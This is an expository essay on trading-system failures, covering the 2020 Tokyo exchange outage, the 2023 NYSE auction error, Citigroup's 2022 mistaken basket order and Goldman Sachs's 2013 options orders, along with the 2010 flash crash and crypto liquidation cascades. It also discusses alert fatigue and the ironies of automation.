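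The storage devices sent each other a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and if one device's heartbeat stopped, the other took over 15 seconds later. A device that detected its own failure could also send a panic message, and if a setting called "On Panic" was on, the other device took over immediately. The exchange and its supplier, Fujitsu, left the setting off because they believed the 15-second takeover would work in any case.

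That belief was correct for the device in the first version of arrowhead, which opened in 2010. The manufacturer later changed the design so that, with the setting off, a panic message also canceled the 15-second takeover. It changed the factory setting to "on" as well, but the specification it gave Fujitsu mentioned the new factory setting and not the change in what "off" did. Fujitsu's manual therefore still described the old behavior, and the company's engineers kept the setting off in the second version of arrowhead in 2015 and the third in 2019.

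Knight's flag and Tokyo's setting both went wrong because people kept a familiar value after its meaning had changed. Testing did not catch the problem in Tokyo either, because engineers never tested a breakdown of the device itself. They cut off the heartbeat instead, and the second device took over as it should because no panic message had come first.

At 7:04 a.m. on October 1, 2020, a memory card failed in the first device. The device sent a panic message, but the second device did not take over, although the exchange had specified a handover within 30 seconds. Engineers had no prepared commands for forcing a handover, and five attempts failed before they succeeded at 9:26.

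Meanwhile the exchange could not close the market properly. It had three separate functions for halting trading, including one for emergencies when the other two were unavailable, but all three read files on the failed storage. The designers had put as many shared files as possible in one place to make the system more efficient and keep the data consistent. As a result, a storage failure that made a halt necessary could also disable the halt functions. In *Council for Recurrence Prevention Measures* (2020), a presentation to brokers and investors, the Tokyo Stock Exchange admitted that it had no contingency plan for halting trading without this storage.

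At 8:54 staff cut the network connection to the brokers instead. But the exchange had been accepting orders since 8:00, and the trading servers were still running, so they began matching those orders at 9:00. Data on the resulting trades reached the market for about a minute before staff cut the connection carrying that data too. At 9:11 the exchange announced that the trades were invalid.

These orders prevented trading from resuming that day, even though the storage was working again by 9:26. If staff had reconnected the network, brokers would have received confirmations of trades that the exchange had declared void. Restarting arrowhead would have erased the orders and trades, but brokers' own systems would still have shown the orders as sent. Most brokers had no tested way to resend them. Those who said they could were all foreign firms and accounted for about 38% of trading by value,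 below the 50% in the exchange's contingency plan. Online brokers said they could not, so resuming trading would have shut out most small investors. As at Knight, restoring one machine to an earlier state would not have restored the systems connected to it.

At 11:45 the exchange announced that it would stay closed all day. The committee considered this decision reasonable. It blamed the lack of preparation, and held Fujitsu mainly responsible for the technical side of that. It thought the damage would probably have been smaller if the exchange had refused orders at 8:00. The committee believed that the exchange's slogan for arrowhead, "Never Stop," had made an 8:00 start seem compulsory.

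The exchange also had a more practical reason for accepting orders. It had refused them during an outage in 2012, and brokers had asked it to accept them next time so that the brokers would not build up a backlog. The policy that made recovery so difficult in 2020 was therefore partly a response to the 2012 outage.

Trading resumed the next day, after engineers replaced the faulty hardware. They turned on the setting two days later, and the exchange began developing a halt function that did not depend on the storage. The exchange's chief executive stepped down at the end of November (Umekawa, *Tokyo Stock Exchange CEO to resign over October system failure*, 2020).

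### New York, January 24, 2023

Everyone could see that the Tokyo market was closed. The New York Stock Exchange, by contrast, opened on time on January 24, 2023, and its staff took 39 minutes to realize that most of its listed securities had not opened properly.

*In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), another SEC settlement order, traces the failure to maintenance the night before. Staff had switched on the backup trading system for the work. When they finished, they ran the shutdown commands on the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. At about 11 p.m. an automatic check of the backup failed, both because the maintenance was incomplete and because the system was still on. Staff knew about the incomplete maintenance and assumed it was the only reason. They manually marked the check as resolved, without investigating further or asking a supervisor.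 This expedient override was easier to make because their explanation was partly correct.

The main system started shortly after midnight. At 1:01 a.m. the central feed that publishes quotes and trades for the American market began accepting connections, and both the main and backup systems tried to connect. The backup connected first for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 listed securities and sent leftover quotes with a price and quantity of zero.

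None of the systems that received these quotes rejected them. The central feed published them, and one of the exchange's own data systems received them and recorded the 2,824 securities as already quoted that day. The main system then treated their opening auctions as complete, because the exchange normally sent no quote for a security until after its auction.

Staff then noticed mismatched message numbers, realized that both systems were running, shut down the backup and restarted the main system. By about 3:33 a.m., six hours before the market opened, they believed they had resolved everything. The restart had cleared the false records from the main system, but the data system still held them and sent them back as soon as the two reconnected. Unlike Knight's staff, who had made their fault worse by removing good code, the staff in New York took a sensible step but did not know that another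 system had stored the error.

An opening auction gathers orders and finds a single price for the first trades. At 9:30 the main system skipped the auction for the 2,824 securities. It canceled the orders meant only for the auction and matched the rest, sometimes at prices far from those in the wider market. In one stock the price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. The first trades also set the price bands for the market's circuit breakers, so in 84 securities the bands were wrong and trading paused almost immediately.

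Staff could see from the pauses that something was unusual, but not what. They investigated and found that the pauses had followed the rules, because quotes had stayed at the edge of the bands long enough to trigger them. They did not ask at first why the bands were wrong. Their monitoring showed whether a security was open, and they assumed that an open security had been through an auction. At 9:48 the exchange announced "STATUS: NORMAL." Staff discovered the missing auctions at 10:09, and at 10:53 they still did not know how many securities were involved.

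The next day the exchange attributed the failure to "a manual error" in its disaster recovery configuration, in a statement that Markets Media (2023) republished. The SEC instead penalized it for having no written procedure for monitoring whether auctions had taken place and for breaking its own rule requiring auctions. The exchange's later changes address both the configuration error and the SEC's findings. It now monitors the auctions, requires a second person to approve any failed check that staff mark as resolved, and checks separately that the backup is off. The main system also keeps its own record of which auctions have taken place, so it no longer depends on the data system for this.

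The exchange canceled more than 4,000 trades, paid members over $5.77 million for trading losses and agreed to a $9 million penalty. The two payments totaled about 3% of Knight's loss, although the error affected far more securities. The exchange had only matched other people's orders, whereas Knight had traded on its own account and had to sell or buy back billions of dollars of shares. The compensation covers only losses that member firms claimed, so it may understate the harm to investors whose auction orders the system canceled.

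## Overridden warnings and lifted limits: Citigroup and Goldman Sachs

Knight Capital had a limit that nobody had connected to its router. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs had limits that reacted to a large error, but a Citigroup trader dismissed most of the warnings, and a Goldman Sachs employee kept switching the flow of orders back on.

Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup case. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices behavior in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace a single order through each of the bank's controls. Their fines totaled about £61.6 million, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings.

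### The wrong field

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London office received a request to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares. The spreadsheet tool that could normally work out how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order-entry system.

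That system accepts the size of a basket of shares in either of two fields, one for the value in dollars and one for the quantity, meaning the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. A unit of the index cost about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended $58 million.

Another field should have exposed the mistake by showing the quantity multiplied by the index's previous closing price. But the outside data feed that supplied the price was unavailable, so the system used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and clicked "Execute" without checking several other fields that showed the correct total.

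A blank field or an error message would have given the trader a reason to look further. The −1 was worse than no price at all, because it made the check repeat the number the trader had typed, so the wrong order looked right. A correct order would have contained about 7,550 units, and the same fault would presumably have shown −7,550, making that order look wrong.

### 711 warnings and one button

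The order-entry system had two hard limits, which stopped any single-stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The soft limits were much lower: $50 million for a single stock, 30% of the stock's average daily trading volume, and $100 million for a whole basket.

At 8:56 a.m. the system displayed every breach in a single pop-up of 711 warnings, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings came from hard limits and were mixed in with the soft warnings. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list, and chose to override.

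The warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. Even a trader who scrolled that far would not have seen the figure of $444 billion, because the system lacked the market data to calculate it and displayed only a message that it could not find the basket's value. The missing data therefore weakened both the value field and the basket warning, so neither could make up for the other.

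The hard limits removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The system then showed another pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation," with the number of remaining orders (291) and their total value (about $196 billion). The trader clicked "OK." Orders began to reach CitiSmart, the bank's automated trading system, at 8:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two pop-ups together.

| Step | Stock orders | Value |
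|---|---|---|
| Trader's mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Order-entry system passed on | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading algorithm accepted | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader canceled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |
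| Citigroup lost | | $48 million |

The FCA rounded these figures, and they do not quite add up. Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the amount Citigroup sold, which the FCA may already have deducted.

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. Most of the rest was held back because the trader had chosen an algorithm designed to spread each order over the day in line with the stock's usual trading volume. Only a small part of the basket reached the market in the first 14 minutes. An instruction to sell immediately could have done far more damage. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times what the trader had intended.

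### Fourteen minutes of alerts

CitiSmart produced 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The team that normally watched for such alerts was on scheduled leave. At 8:48 it had handed over to a desk that mainly looked after outside clients' orders, which did not pass on the alerts. Staff on that desk saw European markets falling. Although the evidence of the cause was in their own monitoring system, they looked for it by calling other trading desks and searching newswires.

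Another Citigroup team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader canceled the basket. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader eventually found the mistake at 9:07, when checking on a risk screen that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown that Citigroup stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares. Instead it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, which was growing quickly. The trader tried several times to cancel the basket and succeeded at 9:10:30.

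### Limits that Citigroup loosened or never installed

Some of Citigroup's other decisions had weakened its controls for years before the trader's override. CitiSmart suspended an order if the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised this limit from 5% to 15%. That was probably sensible, since the lower limit would have interrupted many sound orders, but nobody reviewed the new limit for more than two years. On May 2, 2022, the 15% limit suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold, though it did not estimate by how much.

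A temporarily loosened limit can easily become permanent, because people soon complain when a tight limit stops their orders, but nobody complains about a loose one. Citigroup returned its limit to 5% four days after the incident.

Citigroup had never installed a more important limit in the London version of the system. The equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The mistaken basket was 111 times that size, so the limit would have canceled all of it, and the trader could not have overridden it. London also had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this limit too would have blocked the whole basket if it had covered orders sent through the algorithms.

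Citigroup installed both limits in London on May 13, 2022, 11 days after the incident, so technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the nine-year delay. But the basket limit is coarse. If a trader meant to sell $58 million and entered $3.9 billion, the order would still be below the limit, and catching the error would depend on the limits for individual stocks.

An earlier case shows the risk of removing a check that looks redundant. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff turned off some risk checks in its order router because CitiSmart already carried them out. Because of a software bug, this also disabled a check for duplicate orders and checks on price and volume. One day that May, the router generated more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, and Citigroup's staff had to cancel the order by hand. The Prudential Regulation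 Authority explains that the bank's monitoring staff missed it because the disabled check could not alert them.

### Goldman Sachs, August 20, 2013

At Goldman Sachs, the error was a misconfiguration, and the override came afterwards. The firm stored what it called axes, indications that it was willing to trade particular stock options at certain prices and sizes. *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a legal summary of the case by SEC Actions, explains that axes were not meant to go to an exchange by themselves. A matching program held them until a customer's order fitted one, then sent the pair to an exchange together.

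On August 19 Goldman switched to a new system for matching these orders, but an employee had configured it incorrectly. According to the National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015), the SEC found that the employee did not fully understand how the new flow of orders worked, and that nobody adequately reviewed the work before the system went live. The next morning, the error turned the waiting orders into live ones and priced each at $1, regardless of what the option was worth. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them in less than an hour, all before regular trading began (SEC, 2015).

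Goldman had circuit breakers that cut off outgoing options orders when the rate of messages became too high. When they tripped, an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the firm's trading systems, lifted them. Mission Control staff did this repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee believed he had the authority to lift the breakers and that nobody objected. But he did not have authorization from the options traders, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015).

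His belief is understandable. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policy on the circuit breakers and that the employees responsible for them did not fully understand it. He was able to lift a breaker, and his colleagues' silence would have looked like consent. No one had told Mission Control about the new system either, so its staff had less reason to suspect that a fault was causing the surge in messages.

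A price check should also have caught the orders. Goldman used much wider price limits before the market opened than during regular hours. The SEC concluded that limits similar to the regular ones would have intercepted thousands of the $1 orders. The wider limits left the firm with less protection when the error occurred, though they are understandable when few people are trading and prices are uncertain.

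Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began canceling those it had already sent, but within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million options contracts, covering 150 million shares, had traded. Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million if exchanges had not canceled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. It paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

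### Why dismissing a warning often makes sense

Warnings about rare errors are mostly false, even if the check is accurate. Suppose that 1 order in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and that a check flags 99% of the mistaken orders and 5% of the correct ones. Among a million orders, it flags 99 of the 100 mistaken ones and about 50,000 correct ones. Only about 1 warning in 500 is real, so a trader who dismisses every warning without reading it is right 99.8% of the time.

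If each warning takes 30 seconds to investigate, finding one real mistake takes about four hours. That work is worthwhile for a bank that might otherwise lose $48 million, but the trader has different incentives. Each check delays a trade while prices move, and almost every check finds nothing wrong. The loss it might prevent is rare and falls mainly on the bank. Overriding warnings can therefore be reasonable for the person doing it but bad policy for the organization.

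At two seconds a line, the trader would have needed almost 24 minutes to read all 711 warnings in Citigroup's pop-up, scrolling through about 40 screens.

Hospitals have studied this problem more closely than banks have. Many doctors prescribe through software that warns them about allergies, wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Researchers call the underlying problem alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings because they receive so many.

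A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are ignoring good advice, because many overrides are appropriate. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined more than 157,000 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden about 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged roughly half to be appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides.

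Doctors were mostly right to override the allergy alerts, so a hospital that forbade overrides would have obstructed much good treatment. But they dismissed the kidney alerts just as often, as one would expect if people who see many useless warnings learn to dismiss useful ones too. The study can't prove that this was the cause. Ancker and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence. They studied alert fatigue among primary care clinicians and found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

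One hospital case closely resembles Citigroup's. In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), the physician Robert Wachter describes how a doctor at his hospital in San Francisco typed 160 as the dose of an antibiotic, meaning 160 milligrams. The field was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied the number by the patient's weight and ordered 38½ tablets instead of one. The doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed an overdose alert that looked much like the many trivial ones they saw every day. A robot packed the tablets and a nurse gave them to the patient, a teenage boy, who had a seizure but survived.

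There are signs of the same habit at Citigroup. In November 2020 a trader on the London desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the orders on. The warning was real, because a software update had wrongly applied clients' price limits to the bank's own trades, and nobody had told the desk about the change. Citigroup's loss was minor. The trader later explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The law firm Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* suggests that the system's design may even have trained traders to click through its warnings.

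### Bainbridge's ironies

Alarm fatigue does not explain why the Final Trade Confirmation did not stop the trader, because the pop-up was short and showed a total about 3,400 times the intended sale. An older argument about automation may explain it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt chiefly with industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but still expect a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Research on attention had shown that people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms stop working. An operator is unlikely to notice this if the alarms have worked well for a long time.

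Citigroup's value field fits this description. Nobody can price 349 stocks in their head, so a trader has to rely on the software for the total. After a long run of correct totals, few traders would wonder whether the software still had prices to calculate from. Similarly, the team whose software filtered out 226 alerts could not see what was missing from its screen.

Bainbridge also discussed a traditional remedy for inattention, making operators write down readings at regular intervals. She pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "OK" below a total requires even less attention than copying it. The trader had just seen the expected figure in the value field and may have treated the confirmation as a formality, though neither regulator reports what the trader was thinking.

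The argument applies less well to Goldman. The circuit breakers there interrupted trading and someone had to act to restart it, so Mission Control's staff were not just passively monitoring. They struggled because they did not know what had changed or who had the right to decide.

### How far carelessness explains the cases

The evidence partly supports calling the Citigroup trader careless. The correct total appeared in several places on the order screen and again in the confirmation, and ordinary attention to either would have been enough to catch the error. A trader who handles orders of this kind should also know that $196 billion is an impossible size for a routine hedge.

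The Goldman employee's first decision to lift a circuit breaker is easier to defend than his last. An unusual but harmless burst of orders may trip a breaker once. If it trips again soon after someone lifts it, a harmless explanation becomes less likely, and lifting it again needs a better reason each time.

Carelessness explains much less about how far the errors got. If a New York trader had made the same careless slip, the basket limit would have canceled the order. Over several years, people other than the trader left that limit out in London, forgot about the 15% price limit and let 711 warnings appear in one box. They may have been careless too, but disciplining the trader would not fix that.

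The behavior was also too common to be one person's failing. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum order size in a price-quoting system without the required approval, including 31 increases. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the traders did not know they needed approval, much as Goldman's employee did not know the limits of his authority. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has reported similar weaknesses at other firms. Its *Market Access Controls* describes firms that relied on soft limits or on checks made after a trade, and its *Market Access Rule* lists firms that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business.

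The regulators were enforcing rules about firms' controls, so their accounts concentrate on those controls rather than on whether any individual deserved blame. Goldman seems to have taken a stricter view of individuals. ThinkAdvisor, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, reported that every employee directly involved had left the firm or gone on leave by the time of the settlement.

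The most useful evidence would be a record of how often Citigroup's traders clicked "Override soft warnings" and how often they were right to. It would show whether the trader on May 2 was following the desk's normal practice or was unusually careless in not stopping to read the list. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers in the region did not monitor whether overrides of soft limits were appropriate, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market as a result.

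## How automated markets spread one bad order or price

Citigroup's mistaken orders also pulled down European share indices, although other firms' systems were working normally. A market has no single controller. Thousands of people and programs trade for their own reasons, but they all read the same prices, and many follow similar rules when a price falls.

With a stop-loss order, for example, an investor who owns a share worth $40 may tell a broker to sell it if the price falls to $36. The order responds only to the price, so the broker's computer will sell whether the price fell because of bad news or because someone typed a number in the wrong field.

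### How a sale feeds on itself

Suppose a large sale lowers a price by 1%, and every 1% fall leads other traders to sell enough to lower it by a further g%. The total fall, in percent, is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

provided that g is less than 1. If g is 0.5, the price falls by 2% in all. If g is 0.9, it falls by 10%. At 1 or above, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as a pause in trading or the arrival of new buyers.

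The value of g depends partly on how much other traders sell and partly on how many buyers are waiting. An exchange keeps its unfilled orders in an order book, and each sale uses up the highest bids first. If traders cancel their bids because the market looks dangerous, the next sale of the same size lowers the price more.

This makes it hard to assign blame for a crash. Raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total fall, and so does doubling the first sale. One investigator can reasonably blame the seller, and another can reasonably blame the traders who withdrew.

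### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell 5–6% in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself in case the shares it owned lost value. The regulators did not name the company, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed.

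The company set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The regulators found that the company had previously taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trades and programs that did account for price and time. The setting was legal and deliberate, and the program applied it correctly, so this was not a misconfiguration in the strict sense. But the company had left out a limit that would have mattered only in an unusual market.

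Bad news from Europe had already made investors nervous, and buyers had been leaving the market all day. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said in a speech that the E-mini order book held bids for about 100,000 contracts in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, and only 15,000 by 2:40 (Berman, 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). Traders could easily have missed this decline, because the number of bids close to the current price stayed steady until late in the day. The missing bids were at lower prices, and the exchange published only the ten price levels nearest the last trade.

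### The resale loop

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold each position only briefly, bought much of what was sold early on. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000 that traded the E-mini that week. Waddell & Reed was selling 75,000 contracts, but the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000, and slower intermediaries, which the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500.

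The fast traders therefore had to sell what they bought, often to one another. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before trading paused but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

These resales misled the selling program. It treated trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but a contract that changes hands six times adds six contracts to the volume and still needs a buyer who will keep it. Suppose that other investors trade B contracts a minute, that the program sells s, and that intermediaries resell each of those contracts k times within the minute. Total volume is then B + (1 + k)s. If the program sells 9% of it, its selling settles at

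s = 0.09B / [1 − 0.09(1 + k)]

With B at 10,000 and no resales, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract is resold five times, it sells about 1,960. With ten resales it would sell 90,000, and with eleven its selling would keep rising without limit. In the real market, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. A seller who sets a fixed share of volume may expect the program to slow down when buyers are scarce, but resales can make it speed up.

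### From futures to shares, and the five-second pause

The selling reached the stock market through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. When E-mini prices fell below the value of the underlying shares, some traders bought futures and sold either the shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index. Arbitrage normally keeps prices in the two markets in line, and on May 6 it did so by bringing share prices down. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers of the E-mini sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and that traders who probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the excess.

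By 2:45:28 the order book contained bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts. At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price too far at once, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. It then reopened trading with an auction, as it did at the start of the day. The price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

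Many individual shares collapsed after the futures had begun to recover. The consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The one-cent trades came from stub quotes, placeholder prices far from market value that firms posted when they had to quote something but didn't want to trade. Once the real bids were gone, automatic sell orders were filled at these prices.

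Berman's team interviewed the firms that had withdrawn. Most said that prices were moving so fast that the firms were reaching their own limits on risk, losses or position size, and that they could not tell whether the prices were real. They could not trade safely if the data were wrong, and were reluctant to trade even if the data were right. The investigators had expected to hear about order-routing problems between exchanges.

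Unlike Knight Capital, many firms had working limits that stopped their trading on May 6, and stopping probably made each firm safer. But the firms stopped at different times, each withdrawing its bids, and share prices fell further. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman found it hard to understand that the whole market could not supply $25 million to buy the stock when it was down 23%.

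### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' case against the large order is less direct than many news reports suggested. Waddell & Reed sold half its contracts after 2:45, while prices were rising, and its trades did not coincide with all of the market's moves. Berman said it would have been premature to give the order a leading role on this evidence alone. The CFTC then examined trading second by second and concluded that the order had changed other traders' behavior after a delay of a few minutes.

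CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the report the day after it came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. It also argued that the order was a legitimate hedge and that the program was designed to adapt to the market.

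The 1.3% figure is a weak argument because it compares a one-way sale with a total that counts every resale. A better comparison is with the fewer than 6,000 contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold. The 5% figure is more informative because it shows that other traders did most of the selling in the worst minutes, so the order alone cannot explain the speed of the fall. One would also expect this figure from a program that bases its sales on the previous minute's volume, since 9% of the old volume is less than 5% of the new if volume has roughly doubled.

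The recovery also supports CME Group's argument. The program sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, and the price still rose. Selling at that rate was evidently harmless once buyers had returned. But CME Group had a reputation to protect, and its later claims went further than the evidence. CME Group (2015) stated that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, but Berman had said that the shortage of buyers appeared in the E-mini first and reached shares afterwards.

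Some commentators blamed high-frequency traders instead. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by comparing second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in the price, both during the crash and on the three days before it. High-frequency traders bought as prices rose and sold as they fell in both periods. Slower market makers usually did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

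This finding makes it unlikely that fast traders suddenly changed their behavior, but they may still have made the fall worse. They normally took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, which forces slower traders to accept a worse price. Shortly before the pause, when few bids remained, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped significantly further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. The study covers only completed futures trades, so it cannot show who canceled bids. Berman reported that in the stock market, 17 high-frequency firms shifted toward net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45 and traded much less afterwards.

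### The case against Navinder Sarao

Nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working in London, of contributing to the conditions that led to it. It charged him with spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao used an automated program to place layers of large sell orders above the current price. Because he kept moving or canceling them, they were unlikely to trade, but anyone who looked at the order book would have seen what looked like many sellers. According to City AM's *British trader Navinder Singh Sarao arrested and charged over 2010 "flash crash"*, the CFTC alleged that the orders put $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

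Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He also admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on several days, including May 6, 2010, in a settlement that cost him more than $38 million (CFTC, 2016, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*). A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*).

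According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, Sarao admitted using his program from at least January 2009 to April 2014. His admission shows that he manipulated the market, but not that the crash depended on him. He used the program for about five years, so its use alone can't explain why the market crashed on one afternoon.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, examined the question with more detailed data, a millisecond record of the E-mini order book that included orders that never traded. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the market, which is consistent with Sarao's method. Aldrich and colleagues then tested, on a sample of days, whether imbalances among such distant orders predicted later price changes. They found little or no relation, and any effect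 was minuscule.

They concluded that Sarao was probably not a necessary cause, and that even if he was, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. They found that the regulators' explanation, a large and badly timed sale in an unsettled market, was enough to explain the data. But they could not exclude the possibility that some firms' programs withdrew in response to the distant orders. Nobody outside those firms has seen the programs, and researchers cannot rerun the afternoon without Sarao or without Waddell & Reed to see what would have changed.

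The regulators' account has the most support of the competing explanations, as long as the order is treated as a trigger and the shortage of buyers as the reason it did so much harm. Aldrich and colleagues compare May 6 with August 9, 2011, when markets were similarly tense and the Chicago exchange handled more messages than ever before. Prices followed much the same path on both days, but August 9 had no sudden plunge, so stress and heavy electronic traffic were not enough to produce a crash.

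Even the pause's role in the recovery is uncertain. CME Group credits it with giving traders time to supply new orders, and the timing is consistent with that. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that trades on the public feed were marked as late at almost the same moment. The feed had become increasingly delayed, so traders who relied on it were seeing old prices for SPY. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the late label, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have used the label to identify which prices to ignore.

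The authors called this idea preliminary, and Berman's interviews are evidence against it, since most of the firms that supplied bids for shares took their data directly from the exchanges. But a single afternoon's pause that coincided with another possible cause is weak evidence for trading halts in general.

### Forced sales in crypto markets

On May 6 a firm could usually decide whether to sell, but crypto exchanges often make that decision for their customers. Many let a customer post collateral and take a position several times as large. If a customer posts $1,000 and bets $10,000 on a rising price, a 10% fall wipes out the collateral. To avoid bearing any further loss, the exchange uses software that automatically closes, or liquidates, the position when the remaining collateral drops below a required minimum.

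The exchange has to sell to close a bet on a rising price. Each sale pushes the price toward the level at which the next customer's position closes. The customers may have no connection to one another and may have bet for different reasons, but the same rule applies to all of them, and the software closes their positions without waiting for the price to recover. If there are too few buyers, some exchanges also close the positions of winning customers, because the losing customers can no longer pay them.

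A drop in the quoted price of collateral can also trigger liquidation. Suppose a customer posts 1,000 tokens, each normally worth $1, to support a position that requires at least $700 in collateral. If the exchange's price feed lists the tokens at 65 cents each, the collateral counts as $650 and the software closes the position, even if it has not lost money.

Something similar happened on October 10–11, 2025, after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Prices fell sharply, and the data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced liquidations in 24 hours, a record at the time. That figure is the total size of the positions, which is much larger than the customers' losses. At ten times leverage, $19 billion of positions would be backed by $1.9 billion of collateral.

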